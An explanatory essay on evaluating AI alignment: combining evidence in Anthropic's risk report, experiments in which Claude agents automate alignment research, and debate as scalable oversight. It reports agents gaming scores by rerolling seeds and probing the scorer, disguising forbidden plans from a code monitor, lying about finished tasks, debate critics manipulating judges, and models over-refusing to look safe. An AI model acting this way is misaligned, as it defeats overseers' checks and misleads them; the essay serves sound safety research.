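Suppose that before seeing any evidence, we think there is a 50% chance that a new system is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). The system then passes ten studies. A safe system would always pass each one, and a scheming system would pass each one half the time. If the studies are independent, a scheming system passes all ten once in 1,024 tries, so the chance that this one is scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten studies rest on the same assumption about how models behave. There is a 10% chance that the assumption is wrong, and if it is,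 a scheming system passes every time. The chance that the system is scheming is then about 9%, and passing ninety more studies that rest on the same assumption would hardly reduce it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has to combine evidence in this way. It argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely" in its models. It gives four grounds, each of which alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely": the company's experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce bad models, an examination of how it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. Combining four moderate reassurances into a strong one is reasonable if they could fail separately. But Anthropic's confidence in its earlier models presumably rests partly on earlier versions of the same tests.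 The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

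The two judgements are compatible. A doctor may correctly infer from a patient's youth that he is healthy, even though the blood test she ordered is unreliable. The corresponding reason for confidence in models weakens as they become more capable, and confidence would then have to depend on the tests.

METR's review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as fairly lightweight and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company commented.

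Cotra, who also works with METR, thinks that outside evaluators can't yet verify much, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and companies' claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute. She wants evaluators to investigate for themselves and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists don't have to trust their judgement. Finley's critics could check his work for themselves in 1884 because he had published his counts.

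## What automated researchers do when they are given a metric

Some alignment measures give a score within minutes or hours, fast enough for an AI agent to try an idea, check the score and try another. In two experiments in 2026, researchers working with Anthropic had teams of Claude agents try to improve scores like these. In both experiments, the agents raised the scores far above what human researchers had achieved, and some of the agents cheated.

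### A weak teacher and a strong student

If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them using judgements that are sometimes wrong. Wen and colleagues studied a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model with half a billion parameters stands in for the human teacher, and a strong model with 4 billion stands in for the more capable AI. The weak model reads pairs of chat responses and labels one in each pair as better. The strong model learns from those labels, including the wrong ones. Researchers then test how often it picks the better response in pairs it hasn't seen.

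They measure success by performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (fully supervised student − weak teacher).

The fully supervised student is the same strong model trained on correct labels. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the fully supervised student 80%. A student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. One that matches its teacher gets 0, and one that does worse gets a negative number. Because the gap is 20 points, a one-point error in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.05.

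Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days. With the invented scores above, these PGRs correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, including computing.

Each agent had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings, and a scoring service that returned a PGR for any predictions the agent submitted. The researchers also gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting direction, which helped a great deal. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that agents without such directions soon settled on similar ideas, though they ended with almost triple the human score. A fixed workflow also held the agents back, because they could no longer run a small test of an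 idea before running a full experiment.

One of the agents' methods combines the teacher's label with the strong model's own opinion. Suppose the teacher prefers response A and is right 70% of the time on pairs like this one, while the strong model, before any training, gives A only a 20% chance of being better. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better is

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.37.

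The student trains on this estimate instead of the teacher's label, and the method then repeats the calculation using the student's improved predictions. It reached a PGR of 0.78. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. They expect the agents' ideas to be harder to verify if developers optimise only for results.

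The comparison with people favours the agents in some ways. The two researchers were tuning existing methods rather than looking for new ones, and they put in 112 hours between them if they worked eight-hour days. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, which in effect let them practise on the test, so the true PGR of their best method is probably somewhat below 0.97.

### Trying the methods elsewhere

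To test whether the agents' discoveries were general, the researchers applied two of the agents' best ideas to different tasks, in which the student judges whether solutions to mathematics or programming problems are correct. The settings could be adjusted, but not the method. The best idea reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, because it relied heavily on the strong model's judgments before training, which were much poorer on code.

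A trial at production scale was more disappointing. The researchers used the Bayesian method to train Claude Sonnet 4 on chat preferences with Anthropic's own infrastructure. Their best version gained half a point, which was within the noise. The formula above suggests that the model's own preferences about the pairs were too weak to correct many labels. If the model gives A a 50% chance, for example, the formula returns 0.7, which adds nothing to the teacher's label. The researchers suspect the preferences were weak because they made the model answer A or B without reasoning first.

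The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* contrasts the failed production trial with the near-perfect laboratory score. That article and Anthropic's summary both say the trial used the agents' best method, but according to the technical report it used the method that scored 0.78. The report describes no production trial of the method that scored 0.97. One failed trial of one method is weak evidence against the whole approach, but it does show that a high PGR on two small models isn't enough to predict an improvement in a large one.

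### Shortcuts nobody had predicted

The agents also found ways to raise their scores that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right and told the student to choose it. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also identified which solutions came from the same AI model and which groups of solutions tended to be correct.

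These tricks score well on PGR because they produce correct answers. But PGR is a valid measure of weak-to-strong supervision only if the student's accuracy comes from the teacher's labels and the student's own knowledge. An agent that runs the code uses neither, so its high PGR isn't evidence about how people could supervise an AI whose work they can't check.

Other shortcuts exploited the scoring. Training involves random choices, such as the order in which a model sees its examples, and a number called the random seed determines them. Agents trained the same model with many seeds and kept the highest-scoring result. If luck typically shifts the PGR by 0.05, the best of 20 identical attempts will look about 0.09 better than it is. Agents also used the scoring service to learn answers, by changing a prediction and seeing whether the score rose. Contestants in the protein contest couldn't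 do this, because they got no scores until they had submitted their predictions.

None of the researchers had foreseen these tricks, and when they patched the task, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very tight, at about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully. Testing on harder problems of the same kind didn't expose the mathematics and coding shortcuts, because the shortcuts worked on those problems too.

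The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, and they recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. They conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. The field needs metrics on which agents can steadily improve their scores without merely learning the quirks of one dataset.

### Ten alignment failures

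In a second experiment, first released in August, the researchers took many more precautions. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten failures, including deception, flattery, jailbreaks, invented facts and leaks of private information. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to train it out of a small open model. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, chose a method, wrote it up, trained the model for about half an hour and got back its scores. It then posted the result for the others and started again.

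On each benchmark, the agents' score was the share of the gap to perfection that the training had closed:

share closed = (trained model − original model) / (perfect score − original model).

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap they closed. For three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the three shares multiplied together. An agent couldn't score well by excelling on one benchmark and neglecting another. A method that closes 90%, 80% and 10% of the gap has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of only 42%. If the shares are 90%, 90% and 0%, the average is still 60%, but the geometric mean is zero.

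The agents knew which benchmarks they were working on but never saw the test questions. They submitted a trained model instead of predictions, so they could no longer change individual answers. A hidden benchmark tested each failure with different material. For deception, the agents worked on parts of MASK, and the hidden benchmark gave models other reasons to deceive.

Before each training run, a monitor that also ran on Claude Opus 4.8 read the code and blocked any method that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. Another monitor checked that the code matched the agent's write-up, which the agent had to finish before seeing the results. After training, a capability check excluded models that had become clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. The researchers then took a leading method for each failure, ran Petri audits on the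 model it produced, and tried the method on a larger model.

The winning methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary of this second experiment. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the audits found safer behaviour for almost every failure. The audits are the most convincing of these tests because they played no part in choosing the method, whereas the researchers used the hidden benchmark to decide which leading method to audit. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and judged the audits, so any blind spot it had would affect every audit result.

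The capability check was weak because its tests were so short that it could miss a drop of about 11 points. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten winning methods, and five of the drops were between 9.5 and 12 points. Any one of the ten drops could be chance, but it is unlikely that all of them were. The first release, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported in its main results that the winning methods preserved general capability. The later version says that they "largely" preserved it, and drops "reliably" from the title.

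### Agents against experienced researchers

For comparison, 28 people contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. Each person had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Anthropic's example of the difference between agents and people is deception, where it says the agents closed 85% of the safety gap and people closed 20%. The first figure is the average of the agents' final results over several runs, and the second is the average of six researchers' proposals. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

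Even that comparison is unfair, because the human researchers submitted their ideas in writing and couldn't revise them after seeing a score. The geometric mean especially penalizes single attempts. An idea that greatly improves two benchmarks but leaves a third unchanged scores zero, and its author never learns that one adjustment might have fixed it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

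The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods all really closed 50% of the gap, and measurement error were typically 3 points, the luckiest would appear to close about 58%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and see the result mainly as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing the benchmarks, agents searching for methods, and people refining what the agents find. An hour of an agent's work cost about $4 in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

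The agents mostly refined published methods. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea both centered on training the model to answer under pressure as it does when asked plainly. The agent added pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement, to teach the model to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything it read. On flattery, 98% of the proposed methods used the same published technique.

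Starting from a human idea didn't help either. Chen and colleagues gave one to each of 30 new runs, which did about as well as 30 runs that chose their own direction. This seems to conflict with the first experiment, where different starting directions helped a lot. On jailbreaks, the researchers gave five agents five different human ideas. The agents began with more variety but lost it within about 20 methods, perhaps because they could all see the same leaderboard.

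### One benchmark or several

Chen and colleagues also had agents optimise a single benchmark. One team worked on prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page take control of a model. Its winning method closed 71% of the gap on the benchmark it had optimised, but only 2% on a second benchmark. On a third, the gap widened by 12%, meaning the model was more vulnerable by that measure than before.

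In a larger test, each of three teams of eight agents optimised a different jailbreak benchmark. Each team improved on its own benchmark, but its winner did no better on average than the original model on the benchmarks the team hadn't seen. Campbell and Fiske had warned that a test score reflects the method of testing as well as the trait being tested. An agent with only one test can raise its score by learning the method.

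A model can also look safe just by refusing to help. On one of the jailbreak benchmarks, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80% of the gap, while methods that passed a check on refusals closed 29%. In the worst case, a model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

The refusal check also determined the outcome of a much bigger run, in which 12 agents spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model to do better on ten kinds of failure, as measured by Petri. The highest-scoring version got 48 out of 100 but failed the check. The best version that passed got 22, and it passed by the narrowest possible margin. Some developers might have preferred the rejected version, since it was still far from refusing everything. But without the check, the agents' score would have given them no reason to keep the model helpful.

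Several benchmarks are better than one, but the agents may still have optimised them as far as was useful. For two failures, the researchers audited methods from different ranks on the leaderboard. The audit scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
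| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement in audited behaviour came in the lower half of the leaderboard. From the middle to the top, benchmark scores rose but behaviour hardly changed. Goodhart's law is one possible explanation. Another is that such small models couldn't become much safer with half an hour of training. As Chen and colleagues say, four methods for each failure are too few to tell which is right. But the table shows that a method can make some progress on the benchmarks and still leave a model more deceptive than before.

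### Attempts to cheat

After the runs, an AI monitor searched the records of all 1,601 proposed methods, including the agents' written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones and confirmed cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. One reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor that approved its code. Some cases involved more than one of these behaviors. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, because of a lucky rerun, and none became the method that the researchers reported.

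The real rate could be higher, because Opus 4.8 was checking other copies of itself, partly by looking for admissions in their reasoning. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, since the model's reasoning still tends to reveal such attempts, but warns that this might not be true of future models. An outside study, *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), found that current research agents couldn't locate reward hacks well enough.

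### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

Chen and colleagues also tried their approach on a model closer to a commercial product. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to write training data for a version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, while the released version of Opus 4.8, with all its alignment training, closed 72%.

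This is a much better result than the first experiment's production trial, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Sonnet was optimising the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The score also covers only the ten failures Sonnet was working on, while Anthropic's own training has to deal with many others. The researchers also didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks, which a real product might need.

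### Which safeguards the evidence supports

The second experiment had more safeguards than the first:

| | Weak-to-strong supervision | Ten alignment failures |
|---|---|---|
| What agents submitted | Predictions | A trained model |
| What they optimised | One score | The geometric mean of three to five scores |
| Tests kept out of the search | Two other tasks, for two of the methods | A hidden benchmark and Petri |
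| Checks before training | None reported | Two AI monitors |
| Checks for side effects | None reported | General ability, and refusals in some runs |

The tasks and the agents changed too, so the experiments can't show how much the safeguards as a whole reduced cheating. The evidence is strongest for using several benchmarks, because when the researchers ran the search with only one, the gains disappeared on the others. The check on refusals also has good evidence, since it changed which model won.

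Hidden tests are valuable if they differ enough from the tests that the agents optimise. Harder mathematics problems from a similar source did not expose the shortcuts in the first experiment, but testing on a different task showed that one apparently general method made code judgements worse. Having agents submit a model instead of predictions removes an obvious way to get the answers, though nobody compared the two arrangements directly.

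The monitors that read code before training are harder to judge, because the researchers never ran the search without them. They probably help, since an agent that runs programs to get the answers leaves clear evidence in its code but none in its score. Limits on submissions did little in the first experiment. The capability check would need longer tests to detect anything smaller than a large decline.

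Someone still has to choose the benchmarks and checks. Li and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, tested whether agents can do part of that job by asking Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, to create benchmarks for AI research agents. Working alone, it produced one so easy that Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. With human help, it produced a harder one about whether authors' replies resolve the criticisms of their papers. Opus 5 scored 83 when a person had described the aim in one sentence, and 66 when a person had also written detailed instructions and chosen the source material.

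Each benchmark had only ten tasks, and the result for working alone comes from a single run. An agent can always lower the scores on its benchmark by making the tasks impossible, so a low score doesn't prove that the benchmark is good. Li and colleagues therefore had AI judges check whether each benchmark was valid and its tasks feasible. In one draft, a judge found that the agent had left notes in the test files that gave away the answers.

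## What can go wrong when AI does research that nobody can score

In the experiments with automated researchers, the agents always had a score to aim at. Chen and colleagues consider this kind of work comparatively safe to automate, because a fix can be tested against an objective benchmark instead of relying on a person's fallible judgment. They contrast it with the research that worries Bowkis and colleagues, where people have to judge the results and often do so badly.

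Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents could produce a convincing but disastrously wrong case for releasing a dangerous system, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research. They focus on research that looks good to everyone but contains mistakes that nobody has found. They assume that the agents aren't scheming, although an agent may still cheat on a particular task. They also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next system, because developers would then know that they had failed.

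### From one agent to the next

The criticised plan proceeds one generation at a time. Developers start with an agent they have good reason to trust, and it helps them work out how to align a slightly more capable successor. If the evidence looks good enough, they release the successor, which helps align the agent after it. People do a smaller share of the research at each step.

At every step the developers need an overall safety assessment, meaning an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. It could be a long risk report or one person's opinion after reading the evidence. The estimate has to be calibrated, so if developers gave each of a hundred systems a 1% chance of scheming, about one should turn out to be scheming. AI developers can't check their calibration against hundreds of past cases, as weather forecasters can.

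Small errors add up over a long chain of assessments. If each assessment has an independent 2% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming agent, ten assessments have about an 18% chance of clearing at least one. A scheming agent that was cleared would then help assess its own successors.

Several of the judgements behind an assessment are fuzzy, such as how to combine dozens of studies and whether the research has left out something important. Bowkis and colleagues think people are systematically bad at such judgements, and cite the history of science as evidence. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, and physicists gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

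When Baig and colleagues asked safety researchers to compare research proposals, the researchers often disagreed. This is weaker evidence for the argument than it may seem, because the argument requires most researchers to make mistakes in the same direction. People who disagree may be making different mistakes, and averaging their opinions would then help. Physicists' belief in the aether shows that a whole field can share a mistake, but nobody has measured how often alignment researchers do.

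At first, people would make most of the important judgements while agents ran experiments and looked for bad behaviour. Later, agents would propose new lines of research, invent the metrics and draft the assessments. Bowkis and colleagues compare the people at that stage to a funding body that reads the results of its grants.

### Errors that reviewers miss

AI agents already make serious mistakes on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of attempts. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but agents trained on human approval learn to avoid the errors that people notice.

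Suppose that in a batch of research reports written by AI agents, 90 contain an obvious error and 10 contain a subtle one. Reviewers catch nine in ten of the obvious errors and one in ten of the subtle ones, so they find 82 and miss 18. Developers then train the agents on the reviewers' verdicts. The obvious errors fall from 90 to 9, but the subtle ones stay at 10 because reviewers rarely penalised them. In the next batch, the reviewers find about 9 errors and miss about 10. The agents seem nine times more reliable to the reviewers, but missed errors have fallen by less than half. If the agents also write ten times as many reports, the reviewers will miss about 100 errors, and probably more because they have less time for each report.

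Some errors may be hard to spot because no human researcher would make them. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model taking the test can see the name. A reviewer might not think to check for that. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model could recognise a test from features that a human reviewer wouldn't notice.

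Agents that share weights and training data will also tend to make the same mistakes. If they write their own metrics, a flaw in one metric will affect all the research that optimises it. Some arguments about very capable systems may use concepts that people can't follow at all, so people won't be able to find the errors however carefully they read.

These are good reasons to expect errors that are harder to find. They don't show that AI research would contain more undetected errors than human research, and Bowkis and colleagues say only that it could.

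### Ten papers and one assumption

Sound studies can add up to a wrong assessment if they share a false assumption. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, ten research papers each give some evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. They give no numbers, but invented ones can illustrate how large the error can be and how researchers could reduce it.

Suppose each paper has a 90% chance of a favourable result if the agent is safe and a 30% chance if it is scheming. All ten come out favourable. If the papers are independent, each one triples the odds that the agent is safe, so together they give odds of

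0.9¹⁰ / 0.3¹⁰ = 3¹⁰ = 59,049 to 1.

Someone who started with even odds would now put the chance of scheming at about 0.002%.

But the papers may all depend on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the persona selection model, roughly the theory that a language model behaves like one of the characters it learned from its training text. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared assumption is false. If it is, each paper has a 90% chance of a favourable result whether or not the agent is scheming. The odds are then

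0.9¹⁰ / (0.8 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰) = 5 to 1,

and the chance of scheming is about 17%. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the assumption is false, because a scheming agent would otherwise almost never get ten favourable results.

| How the ten papers are related | Odds of safety | Chance of scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 59,049 to 1 | 0.002% |
| One shared assumption, 20% likely to be false | 5 to 1 | 17% |
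| Two groups of five, each with its own assumption, 20% likely to be false | 24 to 1 | 4% |
| One shared assumption, 2% likely to be false | 50 to 1 | 2% |

If all the papers rest on the same doubtful assumption, the odds can't rise above 5 to 1 however many papers the agents write. Researchers would do better to test the assumption, or to write half the papers without relying on it, much as physicists measured Avogadro's number in unrelated ways.

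They can do this only if they know about the assumption. A shared technique for examining a model's internals is easy to notice, but other connections between papers are harder to find, and a group of papers can be related even when no two of them are. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, all the papers that assumed this was impossible become unreliable at the same time.

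An agent could select a few key papers for people to combine, which would leave fewer connections to worry about. But people would then have to trust the agent's choice. Safety engineers sometimes draw diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to show how uncertainty in one piece of evidence affects another. These may help with connections that somebody has noticed.

### Correcting mistakes along the way

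Bowkis and colleagues accept that later results correct bad judgements in other sciences, though they think this works better in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, than in psychology. In alignment, the correction may come only after a company has released a dangerous system.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* gives a more hopeful view. AI has advanced more gradually than some people feared, through many models, so researchers can learn from one version before building the next. Companies have corrected some failures this way, such as models flattering users or cheating on coding tests.

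Gradual progress helps with failures that appear while they are still harmless. It helps much less if a model behaves well until it is capable enough to do serious damage, because researchers find nothing to correct in the earlier versions. Bowkis and colleagues' argument is strongest for these late failures, and nobody knows how likely they are.

### Leike's reply and Pfau's answer

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike acknowledges that his team doesn't really know why it made so little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025. Its best guess is that reasoning doesn't help with the fuzzy tasks for which the team had correct answers, so techniques for improving reasoning made little difference.

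He doesn't think researchers have to solve this before they automate their work. Besides writing scoring guides, or rubrics, they could train models on examples of good research judgement. They could let agents try many ideas, including ones an experienced researcher would reject, and then filter the findings. Agents could also replicate the most interesting results many times. Even if none of this worked, automating the engineering would still let people do far more research, because they spend only a small fraction of their time on decisions that depend on taste.

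Leike is optimistic mainly because the goal is modest. Researchers only have to build a model that they can trust and that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that model can then work on aligning a superintelligence. They should be able to understand its work because it is in their own field. He concedes that many current methods won't work the same way once models can do things that people don't understand.

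His remedies would help with only some errors. Replication exposes lucky results, such as those the agents got by training with many random seeds. But if an experiment rests on a false assumption, a hundred replications by copies of the same agent will probably give the same misleading answer. Filtering more ideas makes it more likely that one of them will exploit the filter's flaws. The time people spend on a decision also doesn't show how much depends on it. A researcher might choose a benchmark in an afternoon, and agents might then spend weeks optimising for it.

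Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, replied to Leike that nobody can check the fuzzy judgements separately from the rest of the work. An agent that writes code for an experiment makes dozens of small decisions about how to organise it, what to plot and which patterns to mention, and people can't check them all. He also argued that human science is trustworthy because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. He thought a field run by one model, or a few closely related ones, would lose much of that protection.

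Leike agreed that shared errors were a concern. He expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, so they could find such errors and tell the agents to avoid them. He also thought that most of the small judgement calls don't matter much. He added that models could reach human level without going far beyond human judgement, because developers could collect examples of that judgement from alignment researchers.

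Pfau answered that he was more worried about models becoming too good in ways that nobody understands. Experienced scientists develop a sense of which ideas are promising, and often can't explain it. An agent that does many papers' worth of research in a week might develop a much stronger one. People would then have to either follow its judgement without understanding it or give up much of the speed they wanted from automation.

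Leike is probably right that most of the small decisions are harmless, but reviewers don't know in advance which ones aren't. They could get a rough idea of how often these decisions matter by changing some at random in finished projects and seeing how often the conclusions change. Frequent changes would support Pfau and rare ones would strengthen Leike's case, although the test wouldn't reveal a mistake that every version shared.

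### What other sciences have in common with alignment

Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that alignment researchers aren't the only people who need to judge work that has no simple score. Companies that want AI to design products, plan business strategies, look for cancer treatments or improve AI itself need to do this too. They have strong financial reasons to solve the problem, and alignment researchers could borrow their solutions.

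He gives three reasons not to rely on this. Mistakes elsewhere are usually easier to recover from, since a company that bases a training run on bad research can try again. The solutions may also arrive too late. Companies might automate AI development long before biology, or they might train models on precisely scored tasks until their abilities carry over to fuzzier ones, and by then the models could be capable enough to make scheming much more dangerous. Finally, some alignment research is conceptual, which he considers the hardest kind to evaluate.

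Carlsmith acknowledges that an overall safety assessment is partly conceptual research of this kind, because somebody has to combine many sorts of evidence into one estimate of risk. He is still cautiously optimistic that researchers can build a trustworthy automated researcher without major conceptual advances, mostly by running many more experiments like those they already run. If so, they could use it to study how to evaluate the harder work, but they would still have to assess that first automated researcher largely by themselves.

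### Training on easier tasks

Because human approval is an unreliable guide to these judgements, Bowkis and colleagues consider two other ways to train agents to make them. One is to train the agents on related tasks that people can score and hope the skill carries over, which machine learning researchers call generalisation.

For example, developers might want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. Such designs are hard to score, but developers can train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and check its predictions. An agent that predicts well may have learned a lot about why models lie, and could use that knowledge to design better experiments. But if the existing tests measure something other than honesty, the agent will learn to predict that instead.

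Models write well, but this doesn't show that skills learned on tasks with checkable answers carry over to tasks that people judge badly. Bowkis and colleagues make this point in reply to those who expect that training on enough checkable tasks will make models good at fuzzy work too. They argue that people can recognise good writing and reward it directly.

Carlsmith suggests studying the question with tasks of increasing difficulty. If researchers can check physics problems of levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and see how well it does on level 2. Good results would be some evidence that a model trained on level 2 would do well on level 3. But researchers can't directly check the step from level 2 to level 3, and it may differ from the step from level 1 to level 2. Carlsmith adds that the method fails if the model is deliberately misleading researchers about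 how it will behave.

The results so far are mixed. One method in Wen and colleagues' experiment helped on mathematics but hurt on code, and the researchers could tell only because they had the right answers, which they wouldn't have for a fuzzy task.

A theory that predicted when skills carry over would reduce the need for such checks. Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, another of Bowkis's co-authors, have helped found an organisation that prioritises theory. Its announcement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, argues that theory gives researchers better ways to decide which automated research is promising, and that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". A proof would be very valuable here, but it too would rest on assumptions about how real models behave.

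### Breaking a judgement into parts

The other remedy, called scalable oversight, is to split hard judgements into parts that people can check. In a debate between two AIs, for example, the judge may only have to settle the step on which the AIs disagree.

Carlsmith doubts that this can always work. A large team of ordinary online workers probably couldn't evaluate new research in string theory, even if they split it into small tasks and listened to AIs debate it. But he points out that alignment researchers would at first be judging work at their own level, which is much easier.

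Bowkis and colleagues also point out that some of the parts will still be fuzzy. For example, a judge may have to decide how relevant an experiment on one flawed model is to a different model, and experts may disagree about that too. Splitting the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

The parts also have to be combined. Debate was designed for arguments in which the conclusion follows if every step is correct, but the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that may depend on each other. In the example of the ten papers, a judge who evaluated every paper correctly but treated them as independent could overstate the odds of safety more than ten-thousandfold.

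Recent experiments test the simpler question of whether debate stops a model from learning to fool its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems. As "Alice", the model wrote solutions, and as "Bob", it argued that they were wrong. A weaker Gemini model, which could solve only about two-thirds of the problems, judged whether Alice's answer was right. If it gave Alice a reward of r, Bob got 1 − r. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

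Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, much like the quality of the chatbots that Gao and colleagues optimised against a reward model. With Bob, her accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed high. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate had a PGR of about 0.45. The two-point gain is small, but Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy staying high, because developers wouldn't know when to stop training on a task without known answers.

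Bob also learned to fool the judge. In early runs his critiques grew longer until he won almost every time. The researchers had to limit them to 50 to 150 words, which may also have prevented him from explaining subtle flaws. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a shorter account of the work, that Bob still used bold type and capital letters and claimed that solutions contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". The researchers can tolerate some of this because they keep only Alice's first answer after training.

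The word limit is the main difficulty in applying the result to alignment research. On mathematics problems, the researchers could see that Alice's accuracy collapsed when Bob could write as much as he liked, so they knew they had to change the rules. On a fuzzy task, they might not notice such a collapse, or might choose rules that merely produced convincing answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton leave fuzzy tasks to future research and suggest using a more powerful AI judge in place of known answers, but that judge's mistakes would limit what researchers could learn.

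*Research update*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar experiment by researchers who hope to use debate to train automated alignment researchers. Solutions became more accurate during training even though the judge rejected more and more of the correct ones. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotional language. In longer debates, it first agreed that the solution was right, then attacked it in its last turn, when nobody could reply. The results came from a single set of runs, and the researchers had worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for the comparison method.

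It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from the contest between the two AIs. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* reports an experiment that selected the best of many responses instead of training the models. Where optimisation had overfitted to the judge, more rounds of debate reduced the problem, but optimising the critic as well as the solver made no clear difference. In a follow-up, Pfau found that the extra critiques helped mostly through averaging. Averaging the judge's scores across several ordinary critiques had a large effect, while searching for the most damaging critique usually had little. Averaging reduces random errors, but it doesn't help when every critique misses the same flaw.

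Other tests are less encouraging. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that rebuttals did not help, though its critics were free to agree with a solution and so had less reason to mislead the judge. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained AIs on prover–estimator debate, a variant in which an estimator evaluates the arguments. They found that the incentives were misaligned even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

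All these experiments used problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, code and logic puzzles. None required a judge to combine several uncertain findings that might share a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing how well agents forecast sets of related events. A forecaster who treats such events as independent will eventually be proved wrong.

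## How AI could help build the missing measures

Debate and similar methods are meant to help people judge fuzzy research without a good measure of it. AI could also help build the measure, but researchers would first have to decide which parts of that work to delegate.

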